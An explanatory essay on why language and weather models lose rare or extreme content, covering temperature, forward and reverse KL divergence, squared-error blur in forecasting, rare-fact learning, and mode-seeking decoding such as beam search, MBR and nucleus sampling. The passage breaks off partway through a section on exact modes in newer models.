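# Why optimising for likely outputs suppresses rare content, and what can bring it back

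## What the argument says and the probability it rests on

Generative models are programs that learn from many examples, such as web pages or photographs, and produce new items of the same kind. Large language models, the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, do this with text. People who use them for writing often complain that they remove whatever was rare, precise or odd in a draft, replacing exact words with vaguer, more common ones and leaving out strange details. Critics call this "semantic ablation", meaning that the software wears the meaning away.

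The usual explanation is statistical. According to Wikipedia's guide to spotting AI writing, quoted in Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*, language models "sand down specific, unusual, nuanced facts" because such facts are rare, and replace them with generic praise because it is common.

This is partly wrong as a claim about words. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal stories, the vocabulary became more varied and the share of the text taken up by the most frequent words fell by 11.5%. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared nine recent models with human writing, and all nine used more low-frequency word sequences, like "reader-patience budget", than people do. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human texts with AI rewrites and found the rewrites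 generally more predictable in context, though the more the model had shortened the original, the smaller this gap was and the rarer the words were. These results are slightly in tension, but they concern different kinds of text, and a word can be uncommon in English yet easy to guess in context. For example, "testament" is an uncommon word, but it is close to the expected one after "stands as a".

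The differences between writers shrink more reliably. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied over 880,000 texts and found that AI polishing kept the core content but cut the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. In *Voice Under Revision*, contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in recollections that were formal to begin with, so the two kinds of text moved towards the same register. A pull towards the average could explain this convergence, but it should not produce the shift that Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They plotted essays by meaning before and after revision, and the AI revisions all moved in roughly the same direction, into a region where no human essay had been.

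So "models produce what is likely" needs taking apart, and that takes some probability.

### Likelihood, mode and tail

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

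P(w₁, …, w_n) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_n | w₁, …, w_n₋₁)

A text's likelihood is the probability the model assigns to it. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses that the model gives a probability for every possible next word but doesn't identify a "best" one. Choosing a word is a separate decision with its own rules. He also points out that a high likelihood means a text is typical of the training material, not that it is correct.

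The mode of a distribution is its most probable output (or, more loosely, any local peak). The tail consists of the many outputs that each have low probability. An exact technical term, an unusual plot turn and a garbled sentence can all be in the tail.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a later stage that uses demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. People mostly make the complaint about assistants, but they explain it by next-token prediction, which is how the base model learned. Clark and colleagues give one reason to distinguish the stages. In the open Olmo family of models, they found that the excess of rare word sequences, measured against paraphrases of the same text, grew from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model.

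### A coin that lands heads nine times in ten

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely.

Yet 100 tosses of the coin will produce around ten tails and almost never none, because about 17 trillion sequences contain exactly ten tails and only one contains none. Those 17 trillion sequences have a combined probability of 13%, against 0.003% for all heads.

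David MacKay's textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003) prints fifteen random runs of this process, each containing between 7 and 16 of the rare outcome, and gives the base-2 logarithm of each run's probability. These log-probabilities range from −37.3 to −65.9, while that of all heads is −15.2. The average over all possible runs is −46.9. With the sign reversed, that average is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Sequences whose log-probability is close to the average make up the typical set, which contains nearly all the probability when the run of tosses is long. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set even though it is the most likely output.

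*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a coin weighted 70/30 to make the same point about language models, that samples almost always come from the typical set, not the single most likely sequence. Strictly speaking, this is an analogy. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) note in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that the theory of the typical set assumes a process whose statistics stay the same over time and whose long-run averages settle down. Most neural language models do not meet these assumptions. They tested a looser version of the idea by asking people to rate stories and summaries from models that are now old and small. Highly rated texts had log-probabilities near the model's average, while poorly rated ones tended to be too likely.

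A model can spread probability over many outputs even when the task leaves little freedom, as in translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations per sentence from several translation systems. On sentences resembling the training data, the distinct translations covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair.

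A coin weighted 90/10 towards heads comes up tails 10% of the time. Likewise, a model that has learned the right probabilities and samples from them faithfully produces rare content as often as it really occurs. This is a problem for the everyday claim, because if rare content is disappearing, either the model's probabilities are wrong or something besides sampling is affecting the output.

### Temperature

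One candidate is temperature, a setting that reshapes the next-token probabilities before the draw. For a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y p(y)^(1/T)

Below 1 this sharpens the distribution, so that likely tokens gain and rare ones shrink. Above 1 it flattens it. Take an invented example with only four possible words after "The soup was":

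| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 68.5% | 50% | 37.9% |
| hot | 24.7% | 30% | 29.4% |
| salty | 6.2% | 15% | 20.8% |
| briny | 0.7% | 5% | 12.0% |

Changing T never alters the words' ranking by probability, but lowering it to 0.5 takes the most exact word from one draw in 20 to about one in 146. Over a passage with 20 such choices, the chance of getting at least one word as rare as "briny" falls from 64% to 13%.

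Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the default temperature for programmers to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and do not disclose what their chat products use. DeepSeek reports using 0.6 for its web interface, which would lower the probability of "briny" from 5% to 1.4%. A low temperature may therefore explain some of the blandness people complain about, but a programmer who finds the same blandness at the default setting has to look for its cause in the model's own probabilities.

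### The two directions of KL divergence

Whether those probabilities keep the tail depends on how training measures error. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which gives a different answer depending on the order in which it takes the two distributions. Write p for the distribution to be matched and q for the model's:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

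Forward KL measures how much less likely the model makes each output than it really is, weighting outputs by how often they occur in the real distribution. Reverse KL instead measures how much more likely the model makes them, weighted by how often the model produces them.

Forward and reverse KL can differ enormously on rare content. If a model of the 90/10 coin always gives heads, forward KL is infinite, because tails do occur and the model gives them zero probability. Reverse KL is only 0.15 bits per toss (using base-2 logarithms). The model never produces tails, so tails never enter the sum.

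Aboulalaâ shows that next-token training, which maximises the likelihood of the training text, is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from that text to the model. The training loss therefore grows without limit as the model's probability for anything in the text approaches zero. The everyday claim that models are "built to produce what is likely" suggests nearly the opposite.

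Forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a "mode" is any local peak, not necessarily the highest. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls them "inclusive" and "exclusive". The standard illustration, which *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through, fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. Suppose the peaks are equally large, lie at −5 and +5, and each have a standard deviation of 1. The best fit under forward KL has a standard deviation of about 5.1 and covers both peaks, but its centre, where it is highest, is at 0, where there is almost no data. The best fit under reverse KL covers one peak and misses the other.

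Both labels describe tendencies. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) says that the two directions can favour different solutions when the model family is not expressive enough. A model that matches the target exactly brings both divergences to zero, so it has the right tail whichever direction is used. Reverse KL also does not always narrow the distribution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyses training a student model to imitate a teacher, and finds that the expected bias of reverse KL towards a less varied student disappears as the teacher's probabilities approach a flat distribution.

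### Four operations under one name

"Producing what is likely" can mean at least four things: averaging outputs, picking the mode, sharpening, or selecting on a proxy, and each affects the coin differently.

Averaging many runs toss by toss gives nine tenths of a head in every position, which no actual toss can produce. Averaging many sharp photographs similarly gives a blur. When people say that a model drifts to "the centre of a Gaussian", the middle of a bell curve, or talk of regression to the mean, they are describing averaging and none of the other three. On a bell curve the average value is also the most probable one, so averaging and picking the mode give the same result, which makes the picture appealing. For the coin, they give different results. An average is hard even to define for text, since there is no sentence halfway between two sentences.

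Picking the mode gives 100 heads, every time. The rare outcome is gone completely, however accurate the model.

Sharpening makes rare outcomes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of tails falls from 10% to 1.2%, so 100 tosses give about one tail instead of ten. The probability that all 100 tosses are heads rises from 0.003% to 29%. This simple kind of sharpening is reversible, because applying a temperature of 2 to the sharpened coin restores the original odds exactly, but no temperature setting can recover the detail lost by averaging.

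Selecting on a proxy means scoring outputs by some measurable stand-in for what people want and favouring the high scorers. The effect on rare outputs depends on what the score rewards. If a coin lands tails 10% of the time and is tossed in 1,000 runs of 100, the run with the most heads will usually have one or two tails, while the run with the most tails will have about twenty, double the normal number. So selection can make rare outcomes much more common. Whether they are the ones people wanted depends on how well the proxy still tracks what people want once outputs are selected for scoring high on it, which is the subject of Goodhart's law.

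### Zero probability and small probability

An untouched language model gives at least a small probability to every possible sequence of tokens in its vocabulary, including content that never seems to appear. This is because the formula that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities uses exponentials, which are always positive. Eikema and Aziz observe that translation models give every sequence some probability, and the same is true of chat models.

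A user has to draw about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an output with a probability of one in 10,000, and about three billion if the probability is one in a billion. Nobody draws that many, and an ordinary user who reads a single answer will almost certainly not see the content. But if its probability is small rather than zero, more samples, a higher temperature or a better prompt may recover it.

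Probabilities of exactly zero come from truncation, in which the software deletes unlikely tokens before the draw. The common version, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. In the soup example, "good", "hot" and "salty" together reach 0.95, so "briny" is deleted and can't be drawn at that point, however many times the draw is repeated. Temperature is conventionally applied before truncation, and this order affects which words are kept. At T = 2, the same three words add up to only 0.88, so "briny" stays in.

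Truncation is useful because it removes implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that these hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text would then almost certainly include at least one, and everything the model writes afterwards would build on it. But an exact word can have the same low probability as a nonsense word, and a cut-off based only on probability removes both.

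## The view that training on average error removes extremes

Some models do average. Programs that forecast the weather or predict the next frame of a video often learn by minimising squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and what happened, averaged over many examples. This training removes extremes even when it works perfectly.

### Why squared error favours the average

Suppose a car reaches a fork and goes left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time. A model that always predicts left is correct half the time, with a squared error of 0 when the car goes left and 4 when it goes right, for an average of 2. A model that always predicts 0, or straight ahead, has a squared error of 1 every time, which is half the average error even though the car never goes straight ahead.

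The general result concerns the conditional mean, which is the average outcome over all the cases that look the same to the model. Write Y for the outcome, C for the information the model has, m(C) for the conditional mean and f(C) for the model's prediction. Then:

E[(Y − f(C))²] = E[(Y − m(C))²] + E[(m(C) − f(C))²]

*FutureWorld* (2026), a paper on video prediction, shows that the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, m, whether or not that mean is a possible outcome. The paper writes the error as (Y − m) + (m − f), where f is the model's prediction, and squares it. The cross term averages to zero because Y's deviations above and below its mean cancel out. The first squared term is the uncertainty that remains given C, which no prediction can reduce. The second is zero only when the model predicts m.

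In video prediction, training on squared error produces blur. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) pointed out in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* that if a pixel is equally likely to take either of two values, the value halfway between them minimises squared error, even if the pixel almost never takes it. Absolute error (the gap without squaring) is minimised by the median instead of the mean, but that isn't necessarily better for rare outcomes. The median toss of the 90/10 coin is heads, so a model trained on absolute error would give a sharp prediction but never predict tails.

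One of their remedies was to train a second network to tell real frames from generated ones, and to reward the first network for fooling it. An averaged frame is easy to recognise as generated, while either of the two real possibilities would pass as real.

### How much the extremes shrink

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out the size of the effect. Take a target Y, such as tomorrow's wind speed relative to normal, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The prediction X also has a mean of 0. Its standard deviation is s, and its correlation with the target is ρ. The expected squared error is:

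E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = s² + 1 − 2sρ

The slope of this with respect to s is 2s − 2ρ, so the error is lowest when s = ρ. Minimising the error therefore shrinks a forecast's spread to match its correlation with the truth, and only a perfect forecast keeps the full spread of the real weather.

With ρ = 0.5, the shrunken forecast has an error of 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation and a realistic spread (s = 1) has an error of 1, which is no better than forecasting normal conditions every day.

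The effect on the tail is much larger than the effect on the spread. If both the target and the prediction follow bell curves, they exceed two of the target's standard deviations this often:

| Correlation with the truth | Best spread for the prediction | Truth exceeds the level | Prediction exceeds the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3% | 0.21% |
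| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

So at a correlation of 0.5, an event that happens about one day in 44 appears in the forecast about one day in 32,000. The forecast is still accurate in the sense that on days when it gives a value one unit above normal, the outcome averages one unit above normal. But an average over all the possible weather is usually much calmer than any weather that could occur.

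### The double penalty

Meteorologists knew a version of this problem, called the "double penalty", long before machine learning. If a forecast puts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once where the storm occurred and again where it was forecast.

Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring squares on a map. A forecast that puts the full storm in one square has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so 1 on average. A forecast with no storm also has an error of 1. The forecast with the lowest average error, 0.5, puts a half-strength storm in both squares. If there are three possible squares, forecasting no storm has a lower average error than putting the full storm in one of them.

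Training on average error suppresses small features most, because a modest error in position is large compared with their size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) models a weather feature as a wave of amplitude A with ℓ cycles around the globe. If the forecast misplaces the wave by an angle Δθ, the squared error is about A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)]. When the forecast is off by 50 km, the squared error for a cluster of thunderstorms (200 cycles) is more than a thousand times that for a planet-sized wave (5 cycles) of the same amplitude.

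They also prove that the variance missing from the ideal squared-error forecast at each scale equals the unpredictable variance at that scale. When they ran ten AI weather models, the seven trained on squared error had all lost fine detail by day five, despite very different architectures. The three trained with other losses kept it, though one, Atlas, added too much fine-scale variation. The models also differed in training data and procedure, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

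### Repairing GraphCast

Subich and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, by changing the loss and leaving the architecture alone. Their idea is easiest to see by rearranging the formula for the expected error:

s² + 1 − 2sρ = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − ρ)

The first term measures whether the forecast has the right amount of variation. The second measures whether the variation is in the right place, but it is multiplied by s, so a model can reduce it by making weaker forecasts. The repair replaces that s with the larger of s² and 1. Reducing the spread below 1 then increases the first term without reducing the second, and the best spread is 1 whatever the correlation. The actual loss applies this separately to patterns of each size, from thousands of kilometres across down to tens.

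Fine-tuning GraphCast with the new loss took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train similar models from scratch. Its effective resolution, the size of the smallest features it represents realistically, went from 1,250 km to 160 km, though the two figures aren't quite comparable. At 1,250 km, the original model's five-day forecasts have lost a quarter of the real variation. The fine-tuned model doesn't lose variation in this way, so 160 km is instead the scale below which its long forecasts have too much.

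The repaired model was clearly better at forecasting how strong storms would be. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. For the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the two versions had the same position errors, but the original made the storms too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The repaired model's storms were about as strong as those in the weather analyses used as its ground truth. Extremes of surface wind also became more realistic. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary squared error, the forecasts stayed smooth, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

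Other extremes had less to gain. Surface temperature extremes were already realistic, probably because they depend heavily on altitude, which the model is always given. Rainfall forecasts improved slightly at long range and got worse at short range. Rain is patchy and never negative, so it is poorly suited to a method that treats weather as a sum of waves.

A better loss also can't make up for events missing from the training data. Garg and colleagues argue that any model trained on past weather will underestimate record-breaking events, and will underestimate them more the further they exceed the previous record.

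### Regression to the mean

People often describe AI writing as "regression to the mean", a phrase that goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, multiplying women's heights by 1.08 and averaging each couple's heights. The children differed from the average height by only two thirds as much as their parents did, so if a couple was three inches taller than average, their children were about two inches taller on average.

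Galton argued that this happens because a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group, and he compared the result to wine diluted with water. But his table shows the same pattern in reverse. Men three inches taller than average had parents only about one inch taller than average. Ancestry can't explain this, because parents don't inherit their height from their children.

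Senn (2011) concludes in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* that regression to the mean is a statistical phenomenon rather than a genetic one. It follows from imperfect correlation, without anything pulling people towards the average. If two quantities have a correlation of ρ and the same spread, people who are one standard deviation above average on the first are, on average, ρ standard deviations above average on the second, and the same is true in reverse. (Galton's two fractions differ because the average of two parents' heights varies less than individual heights do.)

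Senn's other example is a simulation of 1,000 people whose blood pressure is measured twice, with no treatment in between. The 285 people with high first readings average over 2 mmHg lower on the second, yet the population hasn't changed, because other people's readings have risen into the high range. The same thing happens whenever someone selects on a noisy score, which matters for Goodhart's law.

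The same ρ shrinks a squared-error forecast, but regression to the mean doesn't remove extremes from the population. The next generation has as many very tall people, though most of them have less exceptional parents. The extremes disappear only if someone replaces each child's actual height with the average predicted from the parents.

Regression to the mean can't fully explain why AI polishing makes writing less varied. If a model rewrites an odd draft and keeps only some of what made it odd, the new version will usually be less odd in those respects. But a model that sampled faithfully would add oddities of its own to other drafts, so the spread across all the texts would stay the same. Sourati and colleagues found that AI polishing narrows that spread.

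### What carries over to text

Language models are trained to minimise log-loss, not squared error between texts. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If "The car turned" is followed by "left" half the time and "right" half the time, the model minimises log-loss by giving each word a probability of 50%. Sampling then produces one word or the other, not an average of the two.

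Log-loss also penalises exaggerating what is common. For the 90/10 coin, a model that gives heads its true probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits per toss. Raising heads to 99% increases the loss to 0.68 bits, and 99.9% increases it to 1 bit, because each toss that lands tails then adds so much loss. In an appendix, Subich and colleagues similarly find that, for weather, a loss based on likelihood would smooth fine detail much less than squared error does.

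Training with squared error doesn't always cause blur either. Diffusion models generate an image or a forecast by removing noise in many small steps, and many learn each step with squared error. Their outputs can still be sharp because the model averages over possible ways to remove the noise at each step, while the finished output is a sample. So blur depends on whether the conditional mean is the final output.

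### Rare facts in pretraining

Log-loss does involve one kind of averaging, though, because training minimises the average loss over all examples. Each fact therefore counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose that learning a fact saves 10 bits whenever it comes up, but it comes up in only one sentence in a million. The average saving is 0.00001 bits per sentence. Saving a hundredth of a bit on a pattern that occurs in one sentence in 100 reduces the average loss by ten times as much. A model with unlimited capacity and data could learn both, but a real model may have to give up the rare fact.

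Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. A small model with 70 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 20% of the training text, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when their share was above 30%. The researchers compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for their size and leaves the rest.

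A model that hasn't learned someone's birthplace must still assign probabilities to the next word, and log-loss favours basing them on how often each city appears in similar sentences. The model will therefore probably name a plausible, common city instead of the right one. This error resembles the complaint that models replace specific facts with generic ones, but its cause is missing knowledge, which no sampling setting can reliably fix.

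Larger models can learn facts that appear much less often in their training text. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the measured trend implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They inserted artificial tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. In a small model, training on common material overwrites what the model learned about a rare task before the next example of that task appears. A larger model has room to master the common material. Common examples then cause only weak updates, so what it learns about the rare task can build up.

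Changing the data also helps. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that models trained on small corpora scored much lower on rare words than on frequent ones, and that increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words improved their understanding of rare words without a larger model. But according to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), once a model reaches its capacity, adding data doesn't change the total it memorises, so it memorises less of each item.

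Removing data can therefore increase the number of facts a model learns. Gu and colleagues deleted 44% of the biographies at random so that the others appeared more often, and the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to about 40%. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) used the training loss to choose which facts to drop and to even out how often the others appeared. A 110-million-parameter model then memorised 1.3 times as many Wikipedia facts as it did without this selection, matching a model over ten times its size trained on all the data.

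All of these experiments used models far smaller than those behind current chatbots. The best evidence on large models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions ("Who played first at this club?" and "Where did this band first play?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, had stored 95–98% of the facts.

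Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points and of the popular ones by 11. On this test, the model had stored about 35% of the rare facts but did not recall them when asked directly without reasoning, while only 5.5% seemed to be missing from it. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the model may do worse on facts that are rare by the standards of the whole web.

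## The view that the fault lies in searching for the most likely output

A model can learn the right probabilities and still produce almost nothing rare if the software running it always searches for the most probable output (the mode). Eikema and Aziz argue that this happened in machine translation. Researchers had found that systems produced translations that were too short, and that searching harder for probable translations made the results worse. Most blamed the models or their likelihood training, but Eikema and Aziz pointed out that nearly all the evidence came from systems that searched for the mode. In their view, a model trained on likelihood can represent its data well even when its mode is a poor summary, much as 100 heads is a poor summary of the 90/10 coin.

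### Greedy decoding, beam search and exact search

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, as sampling does at a temperature close to zero. This doesn't guarantee the most probable text. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 60% as the first word and "Snow" 40%. After "The", many nouns are possible and the most probable has only 35%, while after "Snow", the word "fell" has 90%. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a two-word text with a probability of 21%, even though "Snow fell" has a probability of 36%.

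Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam of width k, the software repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial text by every token in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply to get the probability of each extended text.
3. Keep the k most probable texts and discard the rest.

Beam search stops when the most probable text in the beam ends with the end-of-text token. A width of 1 is greedy decoding, and a width of 2 is enough to find "Snow fell". But beam search can still discard the beginning of the most probable text, so it only approximates the mode.

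Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode without checking every candidate, which would be impossible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Their program first runs beam search and records the probability of the result. It then explores the possible texts branch by branch. Because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, the program can abandon a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the most likely finished text so far. When no branches are left, the most likely finished text is the mode.

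### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 sentences from an English–German test set. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was the empty string, which contains no words at all. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1. Beam search had failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept its translations usable.

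The empty string has an advantage because it needs only one token, the one that ends the text. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.1% at the start. A good 20-token translation in which every token has a probability of 70% has a total probability of 0.08%, so the empty string is more likely. For a 40-token translation, the total is 0.00006%. In the experiment, the mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

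Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model was at fault and that translation systems relied on "just the right amount of beam search errors". Their follow-up test suggests that the main problem was comparing texts of different lengths. On the shorter sentences where they could run it, exact search restricted to the length of the beam search output did exactly as well as beam search.

A good model can also have a bad mode, or most likely output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten faulty outputs occasionally replaces a good one. Each good abstract is so improbable that a faulty output becomes the mode even if only one example in a trillion is faulty. A perfectly trained model would have this mode, but sampling from it would produce a fault only once in a trillion draws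 on average. If there were only 20 good outputs, faults would have to make up more than a third of the data for one to become the mode.

Searching for the mode does better against scattered errors. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. As with the 90/10 coin, almost every sample contains misspellings, but the most probable story has none. Searching for the mode can therefore be valuable for removing rare mistakes, but it removes rare words in the same way.

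### What random samples look like

To find out whether translation models themselves were at fault, Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate English to and from German, Sinhala and Nepali. For each language pair, they held back 6,000 sentence pairs from the training data and used them to compare human translations, random samples and beam search outputs by length, word frequency, and which words appeared together and in what order.

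The samples matched the human translations reasonably well. Beam search outputs were usually too short, and they resembled the training data least on nearly every measure of words and word order.

The mode also held very little of the total probability. On standard test sets, 1,000 samples covered on average 6.9–9.1% of the probability for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali, compared with 16.4–57.8% on the held-out sentences. The empty translation appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 7.2–29.1% of the held-out sentences, and in those cases it appeared 1.2 times on average. The most probable output can therefore turn up only about once in a thousand samples.

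This is good evidence that beam search distorts length and vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the models were sound, because a model could use rare words as often as people do and still put them in the wrong places. Single samples were worse translations than beam search outputs, averaging 25.9 against 29.4 on the held-out sentences and 22.4 against 28.6 on the test sets, as scored by METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. But the best of 30 samples would beat beam search if someone could pick it out.

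### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding tries to make that pick without a human translation to compare with. The software draws S samples, y₁ to y_S, and scores each candidate h by its average similarity to all of them. It outputs the candidate with the highest score:

y* = argmax_h (1/S) Σ_s u(y_s, h)

The utility function u measures how good h would be if y_s were the correct answer. An empty translation scores badly, however probable it is, because it resembles almost none of the other samples.

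The ideal MBR output depends on the choice of u. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the ideal output is the mode. If the outputs are numbers and u is minus the squared error, the ideal output is the mean, the same average that blurs weather forecasts. Translation researchers use measures of sentence similarity, which fall between these extremes.

With 30 samples and METEOR as the utility, Eikema and Aziz's version averaged METEOR scores of 30.2 on the held-out sentences and 28.8 on the test sets, slightly ahead of beam search on both. Using the same metric to select and score translations favours their method. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that MBR approached beam search on familiar kinds of text but did not overtake it. MBR was much more robust to bad training data. When about 10%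 of the training examples were untranslated copies of the source, beam search produced copies around half the time and MBR less than 10% of the time.

MBR still underproduced rare words, though less than beam search did. Müller and Sennrich argue that this happens because a rare word appears in few of the other samples, so a candidate that contains it looks less similar to them. They found that plain sampling came closest to the right word frequencies but gave the worst translations.

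In open-ended tasks, MBR can also favour a compromise between different kinds of answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a support agent who must either list steps to fix a router or draft an email requesting a replacement. Standard MBR chose an answer that did a bit of both. On a set of 3,000 prompts with several possible kinds of answer, its choice was the best of its kind only 36% or 48% of the time, depending on the similarity measure. Making the measure sensitive to the kind of answer improved results.

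### Human ratings and nucleus sampling

The most probable text can be bad even when all the candidates are the same length. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate 30-token continuations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Average ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. A continuation of a football report with a log-probability of −74 read normally, while one with −14 mostly repeated the prompt. Texts above the −58 turning point together held less than 0.5% of the model's probability, so random sampling rarely produces them, but a search for the most likely text leads directly to them.

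Nucleus sampling, which most people now call top-p sampling, came from the same period. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated 5,000 passages from GPT-2 with each of several methods. They measured how often the text ended in a loop, and its perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would make each token as hard to guess as it was for the model:

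| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Top 40 tokens only | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Loops persist because each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Plain sampling avoided loops but often produced nonsense, including an apparently invented species called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the nonsense on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of low-probability tokens. Together, these tokens have more probability than they should, so a long text is bound to include some.

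Top-k sampling, an existing remedy, kept a fixed number of tokens, such as 40. That is too few where hundreds of words would fit and too many where only one or two would. Nucleus sampling instead fixes the share of probability that the kept tokens must cover, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model is confident and more when it isn't. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur.

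Holtzman and colleagues' results suggest that the model is also partly at fault. Samples from GPT-2 were less predictable than human text and slightly overused rare words. The model gave too much total probability to unlikely words, so excluding the least likely ones brought the text's overall statistics closer to those of human writing, though it also removed some good rare words.

### Modes and searches in newer models

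Larger models can have bad modes too. Yoshida and colleagues computed exact modes for LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of them. It was empty for 16% and 7.7% with two versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the base model's mode wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, which fits the idea that the mode fails when probability is spread over many good outputs.

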